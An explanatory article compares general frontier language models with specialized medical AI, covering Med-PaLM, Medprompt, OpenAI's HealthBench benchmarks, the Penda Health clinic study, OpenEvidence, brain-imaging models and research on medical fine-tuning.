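# Karan Singhal on specialized medical models and general frontier models

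## Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2: adapting a general model to medicine

Karan Singhal is an artificial intelligence researcher who has led OpenAI's health work since mid-2024. He came from Google, where he co-proposed and led the project behind Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, according to his Google Research staff profile, *Karan Singhal*. Business Insider reported in *OpenAI’s Karan Singhal on How He’s Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements* (2026) that he now backs a general frontier model (a leading language model built for all subjects) that OpenAI trains for health at every stage. The dispute is over whether such a model serves doctors and patients better than a system specialized for medicine.

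### What "specialized" can mean

The word covers three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Medical training changes the model itself, as developers continue training a general model on medical examples. Med-PaLM is the best-known product of that approach. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and changes its input. When a question arrives, software fetches relevant documents, such as guidelines or journal articles, for the model to use and cite in its answer. Specialized clinical tools, such as OpenEvidence, are products for clinicians that combine one or more language models with medical sources.

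Medical training and retrieval don't always go together. A clinical tool may run on an ordinary general model plus retrieval, and its maker may not disclose which model. Med-PaLM had medical training but no retrieval. The Med-PaLM paper published in Nature, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), listed grounding answers in authoritative medical sources as future work. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) still lists tracing sources among the problems Med-PaLM 2 left open. Med-PaLM 2 contributed to MedLM, a family of models for Google Cloud's healthcare customers, according to Google Research's project website, *Med-PaLM*. But the published experiments are about medical training, so they offer only weak evidence about a tool whose main strength is the library it retrieves from.

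### Med-PaLM

Google started with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media and source code. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues tested PaLM on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, in their December 2022 preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. A typical question describes a patient's history, test results and medication, then offers four possible diagnoses or treatments, so guessing would score about 25%. PaLM scored 58.9% when its input included five solved questions as examples. The smallest version of PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 25.7%, and because it had the same training text, the whole difference was due to size.

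Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, or further training on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. This tuning raised the MedQA score only slightly, to 60.3%. A voting procedure raised it more, to 67.6%. The team had Flan-PaLM work through each question eleven times, writing out its reasoning with some randomness each time, and took the most common answer. The previous record was 50.3%, from PubMedGPT, a far smaller model trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. Clinicians had helped write the worked examples in Flan-PaLM's prompts, but tests with non-medical reasoning examples suggested that such prompts prime the model rather than add knowledge.

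A general model had beaten a medical one by 17 points before the medical adaptation began, but its free-text answers were much worse than its exam score would suggest. When it answered questions of the sort people type into a search engine, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", clinicians judged nearly three in ten of its replies potentially harmful. Med-PaLM was an attempt to fix this with a method the team named instruction prompt tuning.

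A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and does its computing on those. In PaLM each vector has 18,432 entries. Someone who writes a prompt chooses words and so chooses vectors indirectly. Prompt tuning skips the words. It places extra vectors at the front of the input, which correspond to no text at all, and adjusts them step by step until the model's output comes closer to a set of example answers. For Med-PaLM the input had this order:

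*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*₁₀₀, then written instructions and worked examples, then the question

Training changed only the hundred vectors *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀, which contain 100 × 18,432, or about 1.84 million, numbers. The model's 540 billion parameters stayed frozen. The "instruction" in the method's name refers to the ordinary written prompt in the middle, which differed between sets of questions while the learned vectors stayed the same.

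Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote the example answers. They answered a random sample of consumer questions and discarded any question where they felt they could not give an ideal answer, which left 40 question-and-answer pairs. Training took 200 steps. A clinician then ranked the outputs of several candidate versions, and the team kept the best version.

To test the result, the team collected answers to 140 other consumer questions from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a group of clinicians. A separate panel of nine clinicians rated them without knowing who or what had written which. These are the figures that Singhal and colleagues gave in Nature:

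| Share of answers that raters judged to be… | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| in line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| missing important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| carrying inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on consensus and harm. It did not improve on Flan-PaLM on incorrect content, which appeared in 18.7% of its answers, compared with 1.4% of the clinicians'. The team attributes this to tuning, which led to more detailed answers that leave less out but have more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the gap with the clinicians on incorrect content is large. Lay raters also preferred the clinicians' answers, rating 91.1% of them helpful, compared with 80.3% of Med-PaLM's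 and 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's.

Forty examples are too few to teach much medicine, so nearly all of Med-PaLM's medical knowledge must have come from PaLM's general training. A small experiment in the preprint's appendix supports this. Singhal and colleagues applied instruction prompt tuning to multiple-choice questions and got 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6% without it. (The project website credits Med-PaLM with the 67.6%, but in the paper that score belongs to Flan-PaLM.) The tuning changed how the model used its knowledge when writing answers for the public, which was worthwhile given the harm ratings.

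### Med-PaLM 2

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced Med-PaLM 2 within months of its predecessor, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They changed the base model, the medical training and how answers were combined, all at once.

Med-PaLM 2 was built on PaLM 2, a stronger general model from Google. Instead of learning a prefix, the team fine-tuned the model, adjusting its weights. Exam questions made up three quarters of the training mix, with about 10,000 from MedQA and 183,000 from MedMCQA, a similar collection from Indian medical entrance exams. The remaining quarter came from just 64 consumer questions with long-form answers, so training repeated them many times.

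Ensemble refinement, the method of combining answers, extends the vote used for Flan-PaLM. The model first generates eleven explanations, each with an answer. It then receives all eleven along with the original question and generates a new explanation and answer, which can draw on the better arguments among them. The team repeated this second stage 33 times and took the most common answer, so each exam question needed 44 runs of the model.

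On MedQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with five worked examples and no voting, 83.7% with a plain vote over eleven reasoned answers, and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. The well-known 86.5% figure came from a separate version that the team fine-tuned only on MedQA. That version was not trained on consumer questions, and its answers were not the ones doctors later compared with physicians' answers.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from medical training, because the paper's main results compare Med-PaLM 2 with Flan-PaLM and GPT-4, OpenAI's general model at the time, but not with PaLM 2 before its medical fine-tuning. One suggestive result is from GPT-4-base, a version from before OpenAI trained the model to behave as an assistant. It scored 86.1% with five worked examples and no voting, while the assistant version scored 81.4%.

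The team compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer questions. Physician raters saw the two answers side by side, in random order and without knowing the source of either, and chose between them on nine criteria. They favoured Med-PaLM 2 on eight, including agreement with medical consensus, where they chose its answer 72.9% of the time. The exception was again inaccurate or irrelevant content, where the physicians' answers did better. In a separate test with 240 questions written to provoke harmful or biased replies, raters judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to carry a low risk of harm, up from 79.4% for Med-PaLM.

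Med-PaLM 2's win over physicians should be discounted somewhat. On the 140-question set, its median answer was 794 characters long, compared with about 338 for the physicians, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped. The physicians wrote for an imagined reader of average comprehension and had no clinical scenario or examples of what raters would count as a good answer. When raters scored answers one at a time on the smaller set, their scores showed no clear difference between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians.

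### The challenge from Microsoft

Med-PaLM 2's record lasted until November 2023, when a team at Microsoft, with one co-author at OpenAI, showed that GPT-4 could beat it without any change to GPT-4's weights. Nori, Lee and colleagues described the method, Medprompt, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023).

To prepare, Medprompt converts every question in MedQA's training set into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning for each question and gives an answer. If the answer matches the official key, the system stores the question and the reasoning. Otherwise it discards both, on the assumption that reasoning that leads to a wrong answer is unreliable.

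For each test question, the system finds the five most similar stored questions and puts them at the start of the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning for each. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times. The answer options appear in a different order each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list regardless of their content. The system selects the most frequent answer.

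This raised GPT-4's MedQA score from 81.4% to 90.2%, or 90.6% with more examples and more votes. At 90.2%, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, which had scored 86.5%, and it used five runs per question rather than 44. The team roughly estimated that written-out reasoning added 3.4 points, and that worked examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. GPT-4 also scored higher with reasoning examples it had written itself (86.9%) than with those clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%). To guard against a prompt that only suited the test questions, the team set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. The average score on those questions was slightly higher than on the rest.

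Medprompt's procedure is not specific to medicine. It brought about the same gains on exams in fields such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, and *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) later described it as a way to steer a general model toward a specialty at run time. But for medicine, Medprompt draws on thousands of medical exam questions with their official answers, the same pool on which Google had trained Med-PaLM 2. In effect, it retrieves from an exam bank instead of the medical literature. The result is therefore good evidence that a strong general model can use medical examples without retraining, but weaker evidence that it can perform well without such examples.

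Comparing GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2 also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models to begin with. A clean test would compare a general model with a copy fine-tuned on medical examples, using the same prompts for both. The closest test in these papers is the small Flan-PaLM experiment of 2022, in which medical tuning made no difference to the exam score. Nori and colleagues thought that fine-tuning and prompting might work well together.

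Exam scores could not have settled the question, as Flan-PaLM illustrates. It held the record on MedQA while clinicians judged 29.7% of its written answers potentially harmful. Medical tuning brought that number down, but Nori and colleagues tested Medprompt only on multiple-choice questions, so there is no comparable figure for it. They warned that their scores did not show the method would be useful in medical practice. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one option marked correct, whereas a doctor has to draw the facts out of the patient and may face a decision with no agreed answer. The test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. Singhal's team found that only 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions overlapped with PaLM 2's training text. Microsoft's earlier checks on GPT-4 found no sign of memorization but could not rule it out.

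All these scores are now out of date. By April 2026 the best result on MedQA was 96.52%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models for *MedQA*, its public ranking of general models, because almost all recent releases scored above 95%.

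## Singhal's case for a general model trained and tested for health

Singhal told Business Insider in June 2026 that Google had since cut its investment in Med-PaLM because AI developers favour general-purpose models. This is his account of a former employer's decision, and it doesn't show which kind of system gives better medical answers.

### Medical training inside the general model

Singhal still trains for medicine, but he now does it within the general model. In the same interview, he said GPT-5 was OpenAI's first model family to be trained for health at every stage of development. He named the stages in *Building AI for better healthcare*, an OpenAI podcast episode from March 2026. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Mid-training continues with a smaller, more selective collection, and post-training uses example answers and feedback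 to shape how the model responds. Google adapted Med-PaLM to medicine only in the last of these stages. Singhal did not say what health material OpenAI adds at each stage, or how much.

In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Singhal said the medical judgement comes from about 260 physicians in three groups. The first gives informal advice on strategy. The second compares model answers, looks for failures and tests new products. The third works most closely with the researchers and turns the physicians' collective view into tests and training data. Singhal said a principle like "do no harm" doesn't settle what to do in most situations, so OpenAI collects judgements on particular cases from many physicians. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in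 ChatGPT* (2026).

The approach depends on lessons from those cases carrying over to others. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that early work on instruction tuning, including Med-PaLM, had found "a lot of generalization," meaning that a small amount of supervised training changed how a large model behaved across many situations. He thinks the same holds for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, although researchers saw less generalization in smaller ones. He was answering a question about AI safety, not arguing against medical models, but the point helps explain his choice. If a model can learn from a limited set of cases to admit uncertainty or ask for missing details, a company may as well teach that to its general model.

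Singhal sees a possible role for specialized models when the data are not text. He noted that a pathologist looks at only parts of a gigapixel tissue image at a time. A general model could do the same by running code or calling a specialized tool, which might be another model built for such images. He also expects general models to take in more kinds of data directly, though he said this still needs significant research.

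Even with text, Singhal limited his praise to performance "outside of subspecialty areas". He thought a bigger problem was often context, because chatbots have little information about the patient and people struggle to get their records out of hospital systems. OpenAI is trying to fix this with ChatGPT Health, which connects to medical records and wearable devices. When it launched in January 2026, Singhal said the company had been preparing for it for about two years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026).

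OpenAI also makes products for clinicians. ChatGPT for Healthcare, announced the same month, retrieves medical guidelines and supports compliance with US patient privacy law. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free tool for individual professionals, followed in April. Both are specialized clinical tools that run on a general model, so Singhal evidently thinks doctors should have more than the ordinary chatbot.

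### Has he said that general models beat specialized ones?

On OpenAI's podcast, Singhal said that, to his knowledge, OpenAI's were "the only major models" with health in every phase of training, and that they did well on other people's benchmarks as a result. He was comparing them with other general models. This was the closest he came to claiming that general models beat specialized ones, but he did not make that claim there or in the February conversation.

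The published summaries of two other interviews don't contain the claim either. The summary of NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *OpenAI’s Karan Singal on HealthBench and the Future of Medical AI*, from June 2026, emphasizes helping people advocate for themselves, while Fierce Healthcare's highlights his idea of AI as a "silent background companion" for clinicians and patients. The claim is therefore a reasonable inference from his career, his remark about Med-PaLM and OpenAI's strategy, but he should not be quoted as saying it.

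The study that started the public argument over general and specialized systems appeared on 12 June 2026, after Singhal's February and March interviews. Spichak's July news article, *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quoted makers of the clinical tools involved and several outside experts, but not Singhal.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, its test of how models handle health conversations, in May 2025 after about a year's work. It contains 5,000 conversations with imagined users, some of them patients and others health professionals. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, a post on OpenAI's forum, 262 physicians across 60 countries contributed. The largest group of conversations concerns global health, where the right answer may depend on local diseases or available care. Other conversations test whether a model sends people to emergency care when they need it, without alarming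 those who don't.

Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Physicians have written a rubric for each conversation, a list of criteria that add points for useful content and subtract them for harmful content. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. A second model, the grader, decides which criteria the reply meets.

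Suppose a user writes that her father has been short of breath since the morning and that one of his calves is swollen. This invented rubric shows how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that a blood clot may have reached the lungs | +6 | Yes |
| Asks about recent surgery, long journeys or earlier clots | +4 | No |
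| Suggests massaging the calf | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 points out of a possible 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

HealthBench's worst-of-N measure is meant to expose occasional dangerous answers that an average can hide. The tester collects N replies to the same message and counts only the lowest score. If the model in the example answered again and left out the massage, that reply would get 16/20, or 80%. The average of the two replies would be 60%, but the worst-of-two score would be 40%. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that the worst results from o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, were far better than the best from GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship when he joined.

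HealthBench also has two smaller versions. HealthBench Consensus keeps 34 criteria and applies each one to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it belonged there. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that models from several companies handled badly.

The test's scores depend on its grader, which was OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 at launch. The grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Singhal went further in February, saying the grader did better than the average physician. Outsiders can run the test, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* is a version for the British government's public evaluation software.

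### The scores since launch

At launch, OpenAI reported scores of 60% for o3 and 32% for GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the newest models, though OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions.

GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard, a set of conversations OpenAI picked because models did badly on them. Lost points can cancel out earned ones, so a zero doesn't mean every answer was worthless. In February 2026, Singhal said OpenAI's best result was around 40% and competitors' was around 20%.

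Health training at every stage can't explain most of the rise from zero to 40% on HealthBench Hard. o3 had already reached 32% at launch, before GPT-5, the first model family with such training. Earlier models may have had health training at some stages, and they also improved at reasoning in general. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the health material and compare the results.

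More recent scores are not directly comparable with those because OpenAI has changed its method. Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, published in May 2026, introduced a correction. It subtracts 2.99 points from a model's HealthBench score for every 500 characters by which its average reply exceeds 2,000, and adds points at the same rate when the average is shorter. OpenAI also updated its testing software and recalculated older results.

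OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives these length-adjusted scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The first three rows change much less than the last. In February Singhal said HealthBench remained unsaturated, but by September OpenAI believed it was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. Near such a ceiling, differences in score reflect inconsistent criteria and grading more than the quality of the answers. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress, partly because gains on it have better predicted gains on other tests the company runs internally.

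All of this evidence compares general models with one another, with their predecessors or with physicians, but not with medically adapted models or specialized clinical tools.

### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, tests AI systems on work that clinicians might give them. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between physicians and AI models. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system that its developers tested on the benchmark, says the conversations came from 50 countries and 26 specialties and include some adversarial cases. It also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that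 sells models publishes the test.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the launch scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
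| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 36.1 |

The top two rows come closest to comparing general and specialized systems in OpenAI's published results, and the specialized tool scores 10.9 points higher. Both rows use GPT-5.4, so the difference comes from what the product adds to the model. The published scores don't separate the effects of retrieval, instructions and other features, and they don't include a clinical tool from any other company. Still, the product added far more than the 1.9-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

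By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 without the clinicians' product, higher than GPT-5.4 had scored with it. The scores come from separate test runs, but they suggest that general models can improve enough within months to make up for missing tools. This would support Singhal's strategy, although a company with a clinical tool can also switch to the newer model.

OpenAI's lead over other developers looks smaller here than in Singhal's February figures for HealthBench Hard, where its best model scored about twice as high as the competition. In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.1 points behind GPT-5.4. A later comparison by the software company Vellum lists Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5, though the newer Fable 5.1 scored 56.6. If Singhal is right that only OpenAI trains for health at every stage, Anthropic came very close to OpenAI's scores without doing so, which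 weakens the case that this kind of training explains OpenAI's lead.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a comparison that relied on physicians instead of a grader model. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses from physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above both the physicians and older models. It also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when it needed to. OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew who or what wrote each answer.

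The same announcement describes GPT-5.5 Instant as roughly level with OpenAI's frontier reasoning models across a set of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. The system cards show a wide gap on that test, where GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. OpenAI may have improved the Instant model after its May system card, or the model may have done well enough on the other tests to offset the gap.

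### The Penda Health study

Singhal's evidence from actual care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a tool called AI Consult there. Its co-authors include Singhal, several of his OpenAI colleagues and members of Penda's staff.

AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's electronic record. When the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must read before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary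 antibiotic.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians, and the team compared their visits with the other half's. Because the study assigned clinicians, not individual patients, to the two groups, it has less statistical power than the number of visits suggests. Independent physicians then used the written records to look for clinical errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer per 18 visits), 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer per 14 visits) and 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories. Some of the improvement may reflect better notes more than better care, since the tool prompts clinicians to record missing information and the reviewers saw only the records.

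In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

Singhal's spoken summaries vary in accuracy. In February he told The Cognitive Revolution about a "statistically significant improvement in diagnosis and treatment outcomes". A listener could easily take this to mean that patients recovered better, as the host did when he said in his introduction that patient outcomes had improved. A month later, on OpenAI's podcast, Singhal correctly described a significant reduction in diagnostic and treatment errors, although he put the number of clinics at about 20.

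The study shows that a general model can be useful in a clinic without medical fine-tuning. Penda adapted GPT-4o with a prompt that contained summaries of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's practice and examples of each colour of warning. The study compares clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who didn't, so it can't show whether a specialized model would have done better or worse than GPT-4o.

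GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard and came out before OpenAI trained any model family for health at every stage. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the tool's effect to how Penda introduced it. Clinicians had used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, and its effect grew once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

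## The case for specialized medical systems, and the demand for patient outcomes

Daniel Nadler, co-founder and chief executive of OpenEvidence, argues that a group of small models trained only on good medical sources will serve doctors better than one large model trained on everything. He made the case in 2025 in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Nadler has a commercial interest in the argument, and his host also favoured the product, telling listeners that it was "inarguably good for humanity".

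### Nadler's argument for restricted sources

Nadler begins by observing that much of what doctors look up is rare. His example is a dermatologist whose patient has both psoriasis and multiple sclerosis. Two newer classes of drug treat psoriasis, and one is much safer for people with multiple sclerosis. The explanation may be on page six of a paper whose title doesn't mention it. Dermatologists can't be expected to read every neurology journal, and many finished medical school before these drugs existed.

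He compares a language model to a compressed image file, a reduced copy of the text it learned from. A model trained on the public internet also learns from health blogs, whose writers may also cover travel and cooking. OpenEvidence instead trained its models on peer-reviewed papers and material from US health agencies, and later on the full text of the New England Journal of Medicine. The models have no connection to the public internet. About half a dozen of them divide the work, with some finding relevant papers and others ranking them. The answer includes references that the doctor can open.

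This removes one source of error, because a model can't repeat mistakes from a blog it has never seen. Nadler's claim that the models are never at risk of surfacing something outside the peer-reviewed literature is too strong, because a language model composes new sentences and can build a false one out of sound papers, for instance by attaching a trial's result to the wrong drug. Peer-reviewed papers can also be wrong or out of date. And if the search misses the neurology paper, the answer will rest on dermatology papers that don't cover multiple sclerosis. A doctor can catch a misquoted trial by opening the references, but they won't include the paper that the search missed.

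Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from frontier models, partly because of its references and layout. He also said he would be crazy to follow every recommendation it made.

Nadler cites his team's 2023 paper, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, as scientific support. It compared 12 models on three tasks involving patients' records. Small clinical models, with 345 million parameters, beat much larger general models that were given only instructions and examples in their prompts. But the small models had learned from hospital notes, not journals, and had been trained further on each task. The general models also date from early 2023 or before, so the paper is weak evidence that OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions better than a current frontier model.

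### Scans and tissue slides

The argument for specialized models is stronger for images, because hospitals hold huge private archives of scans that developers of general models can't use. Tanishq Abraham is chief executive of Sophont, a company that trains separate models for pathology, brain imaging and clinical text and hopes to join them into one. According to the episode summary of The Information Bottleneck's *Medical Foundation Models* (2026), he is most excited about finding things that doctors can't see, such as a gene mutation in a tissue slide or heart risk in an eye scan. This is a good reason to train on the images themselves, since doctors can't write about a pattern they have never noticed.

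Sophont trained its own pathology model on about 12,000 public slides. *OpenMidnight* (2026) reports that the model achieved competitive results after 320 hours of computing on a high-end chip, about 1/34 of the time reported for an earlier model, Midnight. According to the summary of Abraham's interview, data quality matters more than quantity. But if 12,000 public slides are enough, a general developer could use them too, and the private archives give less of an advantage.

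Brain scans provide the best evidence for specialization. On the brain-imaging tasks in *OmniBrainBench* (2025), physicians scored 91.35% and the best model, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.58%. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million MRI and CT studies from the University of Michigan's health system, each paired with a radiologist's report. One part of the model turns the scans into vectors, and Qwen3-8B, a small general language model, uses them to answer questions.

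The team tested Neuro-VL on 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was on a scan, what it looked like and what had probably caused it. Some scans came from Michigan patients outside the training set, and others from 24 public collections spanning 21 countries. Neuro-VL scored an average of 15.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4. It was also much harder to mislead. When the prompt for a scan of a tumour or stroke suggested the wrong diagnosis instead of the right one, Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%.

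These differences are large, although the team designed the test and OpenAI had newer models by the time the paper appeared. Specialization alone does not explain them. Neuro-VL beat NeuroVFM, an earlier model built specifically for brain scans, by 23 points, so GPT-5.4 scored about seven points higher than NeuroVFM. General models also helped make Neuro-VL, since the team used GPT-5 models to turn radiologists' reports into training questions. GPT-5.4, however, lacked the Michigan archive. A general model could still use Neuro-VL as a tool, as Singhal has suggested for pathology images.

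### Models a hospital can run itself

Google also continues to release medically adapted models, even though Singhal says it cut its investment in Med-PaLM. In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced the latest version of MedGemma, an open family of models that developers can adapt. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 4 billion parameters and can interpret CT and MRI volumes, whole tissue slides, series of chest X-rays and laboratory reports. Google has a commercial interest too, as its diagram for building with MedGemma ends with scaling up on Google Cloud.

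MedGemma 1.5 trailed Neuro-VL on brain scans in the Michigan test by a wider margin than Gemma 4, Google's open general model, did, but it has practical advantages. Google describes it as small enough to run offline, according to AuntMinnie's *Google launches MedGemma update*, and heise online's *AI Models for Medicine* points out that a hospital can therefore keep patient data on its own computers. Small models are also cheap to run. BiopharmaTrend's *Google Expands MedGemma Collection With Multimodal Health AI Models for Open Development* reported Google's claim that an earlier MedGemma with 27 billion parameters came within three points of DeepSeek R1, a larger general model, on MedQA at a tenth of the running cost.

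A hospital that won't send records to an outside company can't use ChatGPT or Claude, however good they are. But it can run a small general model on the same computers as MedGemma, so MedGemma is only worth using if it beats its general equivalent.

### Does medical training improve a model?

Google's main results for Med-PaLM 2 don't show whether medical adaptation improved on its base model, PaLM 2, because they left PaLM 2 out. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medically adapted language models, and two that also process images, with their base models. Earlier developers had often used the same prompt for every model, which can favour models it happens to suit. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model and tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

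Most of the medical models were not consistently better than their base models. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did significantly worse in 56.7%. When the team fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on the test's own training questions, the medical language models gained an average of 1.6 points on questions of medical knowledge but showed no significant gain on clinical notes. One likely reason is that many of the medical models were trained on published biomedical articles, which may already have been in the base models' training data. Three of the five authors had ties to Abridge, a company that sells AI software for clinical notes.

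Newer results are more favourable. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen3-14B, a small general model, from 74.73% to 81.03% on a group of medical question sets. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) gave six general models the same medical training, using about 534,000 examples drawn from exam questions, clinical guidelines and invented patient cases. Three models improved by 3.3 to 5.3 points on multiple-choice tests, while the other three, including Google's Gemma 3, barely changed.

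All six models improved on HealthBench, but partly by writing longer answers. The largest, Apertus-70B, rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but correcting for length cut its gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. Medical training also lowered four of the six models' scores on a test of following instructions, by between 17.6 and 31.4 points. That could matter in a clinic, where a doctor may want a summary in a set format.

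The training answers in MeditronFO came from gpt-oss-120b, a general model that OpenAI had released for download. Part of the gain that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured may therefore come from smaller models learning from a stronger general one. Removing the existing medical question sets from the training mix reduced performance the most, which suggests that exam practice also contributed.

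The choice of base model can matter more than the medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models in relative terms. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score of all the models compared.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Medmarks*, which tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. The medical models generally beat their base models, and one with 32 billion parameters beat some much larger general models. But general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic took the top five places on tasks with checkable answers. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth on those tasks and third on open-ended ones, behind two versions of GPT-5. Abraham and several of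 his co-authors work at Sophont, which had no commercial reason to favour the general models.

For a hospital choosing among small models, medical training is often worth having, at least for answering questions. But it hasn't brought small models up to the level of frontier models, and a better general model may overtake a small medical model within a year.

### What happens to patients

That would not surprise Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT. She told Spichak that general models "often outperform smaller bespoke models" once they are large enough to take in text, images or data from specialist fields. The Michigan result is consistent with this, since GPT-5.4 had no access to that hospital's scans. But she thinks that, whatever their scores, there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems, general or specialized, will improve patients' health.

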